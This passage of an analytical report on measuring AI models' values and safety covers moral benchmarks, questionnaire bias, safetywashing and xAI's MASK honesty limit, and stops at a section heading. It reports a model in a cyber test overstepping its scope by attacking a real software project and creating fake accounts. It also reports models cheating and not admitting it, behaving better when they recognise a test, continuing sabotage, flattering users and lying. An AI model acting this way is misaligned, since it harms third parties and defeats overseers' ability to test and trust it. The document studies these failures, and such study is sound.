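Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, argue that where there is no ground truth, human judgment is "the best available proxy", and that people are mostly competent at judging clear moral cases. But collecting those judgments is slow and expensive, and some people who take online surveys now get AI to answer for them. Using another model as the judge would assume that it already had the ability being tested, which Kilov and colleagues compare to students marking each other's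 homework.

Kilov and colleagues' solution is to test whether a model's answers stay the same when they should. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether to tell a patient's daughter about a diagnosis that the patient wants to keep private. The chatbot should mention the patient's privacy and the daughter's concern, and it should still mention both if the nurse adds that the daughter drives a red car. The researchers gave eight models 1,000 short cases, then added irrelevant details, emotional stories or old chat messages. The models often listed a different number of moral considerations after these changes, but the meaning of their lists stayed similar.

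This test needs no list of correct verdicts, but it still depends on moral judgments. A model that always missed the same important feature would look stable, so the researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on the original cases. Someone also has to decide what is irrelevant. Everyone can agree about the red car, but in the Moral Machine the dispute is over whether a person's age should matter. A model might also identify the same features and still reach a different verdict. In another 2026 study, Shaw and colleagues found that irrelevant emotional material shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

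In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) defend language models against their low scores on the benchmark MoReBench. For each dilemma in the benchmark, philosophers wrote a checklist of 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should include. Another language model then checked which points each answer covered, and even leading models covered only about 60% to 75%.

Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written checklists while the models had written essays. When they asked three leading models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, the models' checklists covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' checklists broke MoReBench's rule that the points should be general. Rewriting those checklists raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. Zhu and Lazar conclude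 that models are much better at moral reasoning than the original scores indicated.

Their results also show how much an ethics score can depend on the people who write the answers. A change of 18 points could easily reverse a ranking or turn a failure into a pass. The checklist task may also be too easy. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, slightly more than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Llama's essays scored 18 points lower. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models can identify which considerations matter, and they accept that organising them into a sound argument is a different skill. Examiners in history or law face similar problems and usually respond by improving the marking scheme.

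### Rare situations

The last step in LaCroix and Luccioni's argument is meant to hold even if there are moral facts and everyone knows them. A system in use will eventually encounter situations that nobody included in its training or tests. They think this is worse in ethics than in chess, where an unfamiliar move can at worst make the computer lose.

But this is a problem for every benchmark. Engineers cannot test a car's brakes on every road in every kind of weather, and a rare failure can kill someone. They still test brakes, but they don't treat a good result as a guarantee.

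A model with a perfect benchmark score can still make many mistakes. If it makes none on 1,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of similar cases, because a model that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. At 10 million such questions a day, it could still get nearly 30,000 wrong. The estimate also doesn't cover cases unlike those in the test. These limits are a strong reason not to call a model "ethical" because of its score, but the score would still be useful for finding models that fail often.

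Smart and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcus Arvan, who makes a broader version of the argument. In his version, any finite record of good behaviour is consistent with infinitely many rules the model might be following, and most of them would lead it to behave badly later. The same is true of a doctor with a perfect record, so hospitals have to rely on other evidence, such as how the doctor was trained and how they explain their decisions. Developers may need similar evidence about their models.

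### Naming the values

LaCroix and Luccioni want researchers to say which values a model follows, and whose values they are, instead of asking whether the model is ethical. They suggest in the 2022 draft making claims of the form "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C". A carmaker could then say that its car follows the German commission's rules in city traffic, and customers who thought it should spare children first would know that it did not.

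This is an improvement, because outsiders can check such a claim and criticise the choice of values. It also avoids the dispute over moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni call values "unambiguously relative", which is true if it means only that people value different things. A moral realist would reject the stronger claim that no values are better than others, but LaCroix and Luccioni's proposal does not need it.

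Several of the original difficulties remain. The carmaker still has to turn the rules into something it can measure, and it still cannot test every rare situation, so LaCroix and Luccioni's last argument also applies to their own alternative. Someone must also choose the values, and a company could pick ones that its product already satisfies, which would be a precise form of ethics shopping. LaCroix and Luccioni recognise that deciding which values are appropriate is difficult and that researchers often neglect it. Their formula makes the choice visible but provides no way to judge whether it is a good one.

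They also expect that talking about values will force researchers to say whose values they mean, but nearly all the value alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed named no particular group. This does not show that the full formula would fail, because it requires researchers to state the values and the context, not just use the word "values".

### What alignment researchers mean by "value"

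Few of the papers define values, but Smart and colleagues argue that the papers' methods imply a definition. In 87% of the papers, researchers used some form of utility maximisation, in which a system tries to get the highest possible total on a single scale. The idea comes from economists, who use it to describe people as choosing whatever best satisfies a stable set of preferences. Only 9% of the papers treated values as principles, such as a commitment to truth or human rights.

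The reviewers also distinguished "thin" descriptions of values from "thick" ones. A thin description of respect might be a score for polite answers, while a thick one would explain how people in a particular community show respect, to whom and why. They classed 66% of the papers as thin and 3% as thick. These figures are not very reliable, because two reviewers agreed on this question only 53% of the time, compared with 84% for utility maximisation.

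Some researchers had also stopped asking people about their values and used language models or simulated people instead, because they found human raters expensive, slow or unreliable. Smart and colleagues call this "alignment without humans". It makes it even harder to tell whose values a system follows, because the simulated people's values come from an earlier model and its training data.

Smart and colleagues recommend learning from anthropology, which studies what people value in particular places and situations. The anthropologist David Graeber described value as the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves. This approach could help a hospital understand what its patients mean by respect, but would be hard to turn into a score for comparing models across countries. A developer may have to choose between a detailed account of one community's values and a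 simple measure that applies everywhere.

Governments are already relying on claims about value alignment. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives because Anthropic said that its training method, Constitutional AI, made the models value-aligned. Anthropic publishes the principles it uses in training, so the Parliament could find out which values the company meant. But Smart and colleagues say that no independent party had evaluated the method.

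## Do tests of a model's values predict how it acts?

The European Parliament relied on Anthropic's own account of its models' values. A more sceptical buyer could question the model directly, as researchers often do, using questionnaires that psychologists and sociologists wrote for people. A model's answers partly predict its choices in other written tests, but there is much less evidence that they predict what it will do when it is given a job and the means to do harm.

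### Giving a model a questionnaire

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten basic values, including security, tradition and benevolence, some of which conflict with each other. In the 40-item version of his questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to themselves. The World Values Survey polls people in many countries about matters such as religion, family and abortion. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its results to map countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

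To test a model, researchers put each question into a prompt, require an answer in a fixed form and add up the results. The resulting profile might rate security high and tradition low. Researchers often assume it describes something stable in the model that will also affect its behavior in situations they did not ask about. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) note in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that some researchers have used such profiles to argue that models lean liberal or hold Western values. Others use models in place of human respondents.

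Psychologists trust a questionnaire about extraversion only if people who score high on it also behave in a more extraverted way. Few tests of models' values have been checked like this, and most have not been given the easier check of whether they produce the same result twice. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 instruments for measuring a model's values or cultural outlook and found that only three reported any reliability statistics.

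Studies comparing models' stated values with their behaviour have found a weak link. Didenko and colleagues cite one study in which a model's values correlated with its own ratings of matching actions at about 0.1 to 0.3. Another found correlations below 0.3 between a model's values and its behaviour in a donation task. A correlation of 0.3 would mean that stated values account for about 9% of the variation in behaviour.

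### Reverse-worded questions

Part of the trouble may be that models react to the form of a question as well as its content. Personality questionnaires guard against this by wording some items in the opposite direction. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", so the researcher reverses the score on the second item before adding up the total. The table shows three respondents on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree).

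| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Anxiety by the first item | Anxiety by the second item, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Calm person | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Model that always answers 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The model looks anxious by one item and calm by the other, although it has only a habit of picking 4. With both kinds of item, researchers can separate the habit from the trait. If *F* is a respondent's average answer to the normally worded items and *R* the average answer to the reverse-worded ones, then

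trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

The model in the table has a trait score of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of +1. Both people have a bias of zero.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 language models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. If traits drive the answers, respondents who agree more with items describing a trait should agree less with items describing its opposite. Among people, the correlation between agreement with the two kinds of item ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across five personality traits. Among models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool". Five models gave the same number for every item, but the pattern held without them.

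The share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + correlation) / 2. For neuroticism, the trait in the example, the correlation is +0.68 in models and −0.82 in people, so bias accounts for 84% of the differences between models and 9% of those between people. Across all five traits, the share was 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

These percentages would be high even for a sound questionnaire if all 56 models had nearly the same personality. That is possible, since companies train their models to be similar kinds of assistant. But such assistants should score high on agreeableness, and the models' scores clustered near the middle of the scale on every trait.

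The researchers then looked at 29 instruments, 24 of them about taking risks. Some are tasks rather than questionnaires, such as choosing between two lotteries, but they have the same problem. A model that tends to pick option B will seem bold if B is the risky lottery and cautious if B is the safe one. The more reversed items an instrument had, the less consistent the models' answers were, with a correlation of −0.95 across the instruments (−0.41 for people). On instruments with few or no reversed items, a standard measure of reliability reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. Someone could therefore make a model look bold or calm by choosing which items to include.

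Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom. The ten proprietary models in the sample had about half the average bias of the open ones (0.23 against 0.48), but the average human respondent had only 0.09. Companies train chatbots to please people, which might make them say yes too often but doesn't explain why the models leaned in different directions. Survey researchers call saying yes too often acquiescence bias, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its effect in people.

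This evidence concerns personality and risk. Meyer and colleagues did not test value questionnaires, which may be somewhat less vulnerable because a Schwartz profile is mainly about priorities. A model that adds one point to every rating will still rank security above tradition. A bias towards the first or second option would do more damage in tests that ask for a choice.

Other evidence suggests that wording affects answers about values. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes models that endorse both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert", and moral judgments that change when the label "Case 1" becomes "(A)". Lin calls findings that vanish under such changes "measurement phantoms".

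### From answers to actions

Even a questionnaire with perfectly balanced items would measure only how a model answers questions. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that these answers are a poor guide to how agents behave. An agent is a model combined with a scaffold, the software that feeds it information and turns its output into actions such as sending an email or running code.

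In one widely cited test, the model plays a babysitter and must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. A model can pass this test by recognising the nicer option.

The harder example is about a model's own survival. In a questionnaire, researchers might tell a model that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow, and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent working inside a company would more likely learn this from a cheerful email about the new model, alongside lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a list of files. The agent would have to work out what the email implied. Nobody would tell it that it faced a moral choice or limit its answer to yes or no.

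Anyone who infers the agent's conduct from the questionnaire has to assume that none of these differences matters much. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point to a second assumption, that a model can predict its own behaviour in a situation it has never been in and will report the prediction accurately. Nyrup's doubt about LaCroix's theory applies here too, since the model may have no usable information about itself.

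They admit that their case is preliminary and that only experiments can settle it. The argument also doesn't apply to some questionnaires, such as those that test whether a model can predict people's moral judgments. People show a similar gap, since answering questions in a medical ethics exam is very different from working a night shift on a ward. But hospitals have generations of experience with how students who pass the exam turn out, and no comparable record exists for agents.

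### An attack that the model called harmful

An incident in Britain in July 2026 provided an unusually direct test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left the model connected to the internet and switched off the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases. In nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed and did no harm.

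Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation to find out why. They gave the model a summary of its work so far, then let it carry on in some trials and asked it in others whether going ahead would be harmful. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

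They also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

An evaluator who had only questioned Mythos 5 would have correctly learned that it could recognize the attack as wrong, but this would not have helped predict what it did. The questions were about harm, not about what the model would do next, so the experiment does not show that models mispredict their own behavior. But most value questionnaires also collect judgments of this kind, and in this experiment the model's conduct did not follow its judgment.

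Mythos 5 is an extreme case. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less marked problems in models from other companies. If all four models in Anthropic's comparison would call the attack harmful, they would score the same on a questionnaire, and a buyer could not tell the dangerous one from the rest.

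Other work at AISI gives further reason not to rely on what models report. The institute has tested models for cheating, meaning completing a task by an unauthorised route. Every model it tested tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

### When a model recognises a test

Observing how a model behaves is better than asking it about its values, but only if it behaves the same way outside tests. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 2% of them. If the next version recognises 95%, it will misbehave in only 0.5%. The new version will look four times safer, although both versions misbehave 10% of the time in real use.

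Something like this may have happened in the British investigation. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but AISI found that they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both could have contributed, and counting attacks is not enough to separate their effects.

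Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes everyone around it is fictional may attack them as a player would in a video game. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute said in August it did not yet know how far the agent had believed the scenario was fictional. In the later replays, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated.

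Järviniemi and colleagues do not accept the model's belief that its targets were simulated as an excuse. The model gave invalid reasons for its conclusion, and The Indian Express reports that it never made the opposite error of mistaking a simulated person for a real one. The institute calls this motivated reasoning. If the belief had been driving the attacks, evidence that the target was real should also have reduced them. The model may have had good grounds to distrust that evidence in the replays, where the people really were simulated, but the people in July were real. A model that can so easily persuade itself that a stranger is fictional is dangerous, whatever it would do if it knew the truth. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

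Good behaviour in a test deserves less trust if the model recognised the test, and a list of 40 questions about values is very easy to recognise as one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes more realistic tests that models could not reliably tell from actual use, though it still lists models' awareness of being tested as a limitation. In another set of trials, AISI started models partway through an act of sabotage to see whether they would continue it. Claude Mythos Preview continued in 7% of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. AISI asks readers to interpret these figures cautiously, partly because models are getting better at noticing tests.

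### Asking the same thing in different ways

Researchers have responded to these problems by building tests with built-in consistency checks. STONIC, by Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), presents each model with the same 5,144 situations in several formats. The model rates possible responses one at a time, chooses between them in pairs, and writes its own answer, which it later compares with the prepared ones by choosing between them. The researchers present every pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option is not mistaken for a preference.

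In one situation, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about emotional support and financial advice. When it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. When it wrote its own answer, it focused mostly on legal options, safety and regaining control. A single profile averaged from these three results would not accurately describe any of them.

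The formats agreed better overall than in that example. Of 35 model set-ups, 17 gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. The median set-up chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance. Ten of the 17 met all the researchers' conditions for concluding that ratings predict choices. Models' rankings of the ten Schwartz values were fairly similar between ratings and choices (a median correlation of 0.73) but less so between ratings and free answers (0.43).

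Most consistently, models preferred their own earlier answers. The median was 0.79 on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means a model always chose its own answer, whichever order the answers were shown in. This could reflect stable priorities, but models may also just favour text that sounds like their own.

Free answers are hard to score, because someone has to decide which value a paragraph expresses. Chetvergov and colleagues compared five automated methods, and some pairs picked the same leading value in only about a third of answers. No set-up met the requirements for claiming that its ratings and free answers express the same set of values. Free answers had an even weaker link to an ordinary questionnaire, the 40 Schwartz portraits. Didenko and colleagues report that the median correlation between a model's answers to the two was 0.04 in STONIC's data.

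STONIC covers only models whose weights are public, because the researchers also study the models' internal states, so it leaves out the leading commercial systems. It also doesn't test how models act. It has them choose between two paragraphs about what to do, which is only slightly closer to conduct than rating a portrait.

### Comparing models and countries

GYROval has a more modest aim than a complete profile of a model's values. Didenko and colleagues wrote scenarios with two defensible options, one for each end of an Inglehart–Welzel axis. A model's score is the share of its choices at one end. They tested 20 models in different roles and on different topics, and retested 11 of them in Russian and with a different randomness setting.

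Changing the framing moved the scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same. For example, one model might choose the secular option 60% of the time as a manager and 40% as a teacher, while another chooses it 50% and 30% of the time. The first model is more secular than the second in both roles, but it favors the secular option over the traditional one only as a manager. If a company published only the first model's 60%, it would be reporting how the model chooses in the manager scenarios, which may not hold in other roles.

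A stable ranking makes GYROval reliable but doesn't show that it predicts anything. A ministry that wanted the more traditional of two models could use GYROval to help choose, but not to predict what either model would do with access to citizens' files.

Johnson developed the World Values Benchmark during an internship at Google to compare the distribution of a model's answers with those of people in different countries. Johnson estimates the model's distribution from the probability it assigns to each possible answer, averaging over several wordings of the question for steadier results and correcting for any general preference for certain answer words.

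On a question about whether people would object to gay neighbours, the responses of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from Dutch ones. This result describes the text to which PaLM assigned a high probability. It doesn't show that a chatbot built on PaLM would treat gay users badly, or that one with responses closer to Dutch ones would treat them well. PaLM is long out of date, and the method is hard to repeat on newer commercial models because companies rarely let outsiders see these probabilities.

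### Models that judge each other

EigenBench starts from a description of the desired values, which *Measuring AI Values* (Levine, 2026) calls a constitution. Models respond to everyday scenarios without seeing the constitution. Other models then compare the responses in pairs, without knowing which model wrote which, and pick the one that fits the constitution better. A Bradley-Terry calculation turns these choices into scores, as it does with choices made by human raters.

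Unusually, judges with higher scores get more weight, on the theory that a kind model is a better judge of kindness. Suppose model A, as a judge, gives 80% of its trust to its own responses and 20% to B's, while B gives 60% to A's and 40% to its own. If both judges had equal weight, A would score 70%. But A's higher score gives its judgments more weight than B's, which raises A's score and therefore its weight again. The process settles when A has 75%, because 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%. Google's original method for ranking web pages used the same mathematics.

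Levine tested the method on 448 graduate-level science questions without showing the judges the correct answers. The method's ranking of 15 models had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true ranking, meaning it put roughly 88% of pairs in the right order. That is impressive, but a model that knows more science is a better judge of science, and nobody has an answer key to check whether a kinder model is a better judge of kindness. If all the models mistook flattery for kindness, they would agree with each other and reward it. Human judges' ratings did fall within the range of disagreement among the models, which is somewhat reassuring, though people also tend to like flattery.

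EigenBench also detects deliberate changes. A small Llama model scored 1426 on a constitution about being loving, and 1573 after training on it. The untrained model scored 1579 when instructed to be loving. The score therefore doesn't show whether the behavior comes from training or from an instruction. A hospital would presumably care which one made its chatbot kind, because the next supplier might delete the instruction.

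When Levine gave five models five different personas each, the personas accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the models for 21%. Levine takes the 21% as evidence that a model's character is real and persists, and it is at least evidence that something persists. But in this experiment, you could predict a score far better from the persona than from the model.

Levine acknowledges that EigenBench measures behaviour, while values are internal. But this behaviour is a written response to a written scenario, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young include EigenBench among the questionnaire-style tests they criticise.

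### Is "values" the right word?

In the ordinary sense, a person's values guide what they do in many situations. Models show some continuity of this kind, and Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding too early that they have no dispositions. Tests written for people may be the wrong ones for models, since an item like "I like to go to parties" makes little sense for a chatbot. But so far researchers have mostly found continuity between one piece of a model's writing and another.

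People also act against their values. A surgeon who believes in hygiene may skip washing her hands on a busy day. Her colleagues would still say she values hygiene, because she washes her hands on most days, is embarrassed when someone notices a lapse, and washes them when reminded. Reminding Mythos 5 that its target was a real person did not work, so the usual grounds are missing for saying that it valued the person's safety but gave in to temptation. It is simpler to say that the model could identify the harm, but that identifying it made little difference in this setting.

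Lin recommends cautious names for whatever a test measures, and new names for constructs that fail validation. "Propensity" is a safer word than "values" because it prompts readers to ask when the model behaves that way. LaCroix and Luccioni's formula, in which a model aligns with certain values in a certain context, allows for those conditions. A supplier could tell a hospital that its chatbot refused to show a patient's records to relatives in 97 of 100 trials. It could add that the chatbot had access to the records in every trial and that nothing in the conversations suggested a test. This claim is less striking than "our model values privacy", but the hospital could repeat the trials and would know that they did not cover, say, a request from the police.

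The word "values" still fits what a company was aiming for. Anthropic's published principles state values in the ordinary sense, because people wrote them and can defend them. But when a company uses "our model's values" for both the principles and the model's behaviour, readers cannot tell whether it is describing how it hopes the model will behave or how the model does behave.

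## How can test scores make an AI system look safer than it is?

A company that wants to show how its model behaves will usually publish test scores. Suppose a supplier replaces a hospital's chatbot with a larger model, the score on a medical ethics test rises from 70 to 85, and the supplier advertises the new chatbot as safer. If any model of that size would have gained the same 15 points, the advertisement is safetywashing even though the score is accurate, because the supplier is taking credit for safety work that nobody did.

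In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how many safety benchmarks can make an AI system look safer than it is. Several of these researchers later built the MASK honesty test.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

They began with a table of 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread. Otherwise, tests whose scores varied more would have counted for more.

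They then combined the 12 columns into a single capability score with principal component analysis, which chooses weights that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible, while the squares of the weights add up to one. With only two tests whose scores tend to rise together, both weights would be about 0.71, so a model one standard deviation above average on each would score 1.41. In the real data, the capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation between models. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

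Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then without ties

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on safety. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 4, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They also repeated the comparison using training compute in place of capability for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate.

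| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% | 83% |
| MT-Bench | Holding a good conversation, as graded by another model | 79% | 80% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American social stereotypes | 29% | 3% |
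| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safety training | −31% | −15% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −50% | −32% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% | −67% |

For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore tracked general ability about as closely as one maths exam tracks another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. On many of these, a developer could expect a better safety score just by spending more on training.

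This is a 2024 finding about models that companies have long since replaced. Later studies did not repeat the method exactly, but they point the same way. In 2026, Desai and colleagues compared 53 models and also found a bias test that behaved more like a reasoning test. The 2025 MASK results fit the other half of the pattern, since accuracy rose with scale but honesty did not. When Ren and colleagues announced that benchmark, they cautioned that other versions of their honesty measure gave weaker correlations, so they were confident that honesty did not improve with scale but less sure that it got worse.

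### Knowing what is right and doing it

ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both test machine ethics, but more capable models tend to score better on ETHICS and worse on MACHIAVELLI. ETHICS mostly tests knowledge, such as whether a model can tell that breaking a promise to a friend is wrong, and models that have learned more in general have usually learned this too. MACHIAVELLI tests how a model tends to behave, by giving it a goal in a game and recording what it does to reach that goal.

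Ren and colleagues describe the correlations for MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy as low, which is a little misleading. The −67% correlation for sycophancy is strong but in the wrong direction, since the more capable models flattered users more. Such a test is hard to use for safetywashing because a developer cannot raise the score just by building a bigger model.

They also warn against relying on the distinction between knowledge and propensity without checking it, because plausible arguments about what a test measures often turn out to be wrong. One of their examples is calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers commonly use two measures of calibration, and lower scores are better on both. Calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and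 the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| Model | How often it is right | Confidence it states | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
| C | 90% | 99% | 0.09 | 0.098 |

For a model that always states the same confidence, the Brier score is the square of the calibration error plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Model B is exactly as confident as it should be and model C is overconfident, but C gets a much better Brier score because it is right more often. A company that replaced B with C could truthfully report a large improvement on a well-known measure of calibration. Across real chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for calibration error. The Brier score works well for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy hardly changes.

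Developers can misreport a capability test as a safety test even when its designers labelled it carefully. The bias benchmark BBQ asks questions such as which of two people was using drugs. In the ambiguous version, the text does not contain the answer, so a model that names someone may be relying on a stereotype. The designers included a second version, in which the text gives the answer, to check reading comprehension. Scores on this second version had a 77% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting them as a safety result.

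### What a correlation cannot settle

A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A hospital chatbot that knows more about medicines will probably recommend fewer dangerous doses, and patients benefit whether that knowledge came from safety work or from a larger training run. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve with capability, but conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that larger models will not solve and that developers should not claim credit for improvements that come from scale.

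Other risks may also grow as the score improves. One test measures knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, and it gives higher scores to models that know less. Its scores had a −87.5% correlation with capability, meaning that more capable models tended to have more of this knowledge. A supplier that reported only its ethics score would omit this increased risk.

A low correlation proves even less, because a test that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. A weak model can look safe on the weapons test because it can answer few questions correctly on any subject.

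The cause of the high correlations is also unclear. Companies that can afford the most computation can usually afford more safety training too. If both raised safety scores, those scores would rise with capability across models, even though safety training caused part of the increase. Developers could separate the two effects by giving copies of one model different safety training and testing each copy. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have adopted similar rules before, but later work often ignored them because using a better model was the easiest way to get a better score.

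The range of models also matters. This sample included models with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and others with at least 70 billion. Height predicts basketball ability much better in a whole school than in a professional team. Similarly, scores on a safety test may correlate with capability across that range of models but not among the few leading ones a hospital would consider.

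### xAI's limit on lying

Some companies promise to release a model only if its test score meets a limit. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (20 August 2025) set such a limit on the MASK test, allowing release only if the model lied in fewer than half of cases. This was the framework's only numerical limit for the risk of people losing control of a model. At least seven of xAI's models have a score on some version of MASK.

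| Model | Date of xAI's report | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
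| Grok 4.6 | Later in 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the limit six days after xAI published that limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that the rate was higher than Grok 4's but did not mention the limit. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer any request that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited. The company also wrote that the result raised no serious concern, since it did not expect many people to use a coding model as a general assistant.

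That reason is weak. In the same document, xAI said it ran the general tests because people could use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that losing control is arguably a greater risk with a coding agent, which can act, than with a chatbot. The framework allowed for releases whose benefits outweigh the risk identified by one benchmark, but xAI did not argue that this release was one of them.

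A single dishonesty rate for Grok 4 Fast would have hidden that the model was over the limit in one of its two modes. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the model can skip its reasoning step to answer more quickly. Microsoft Azure's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for Microsoft's cloud customers, gives the dishonesty rates as 47% with reasoning and 63% without.

Grok 4.1 barely passed. If the test's 1,000 questions were a random sample, a measured rate of 49% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could be between 46% and 52%. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also shows how a true sentence can give the wrong impression. xAI wrote that honesty training had lowered the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies and that similar training had reduced its sycophancy. Yet both figures were worse than Grok 4's, and the sycophancy rate had risen from 7%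 to 19% with reasoning and 23% without. The training may well have improved scores that were even worse before, but readers would need those earlier scores to know.

Instructions can also change the score. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that a standing instruction to be honest sharply reduced the model's deception. xAI included that instruction in the product, which is a legitimate safeguard. Ren and colleagues found a smaller effect when they told models to always be honest. Honesty improved by about 12%, but the models still told many lies. A score obtained this way describes the model together with the instruction, so it may not apply when a business customer writes different instructions.

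A more basic objection is that the limit would have shown little even if every model had met it, because a system could lie on 499 of 1,000 questions and still pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. That claim is a little too strong, because a model that readily lies to its developers would be harder to control. But MASK tests whether a model will misstate facts in a written answer, so a model could pass while hiding sabotage in a computer program.

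### When the test changes

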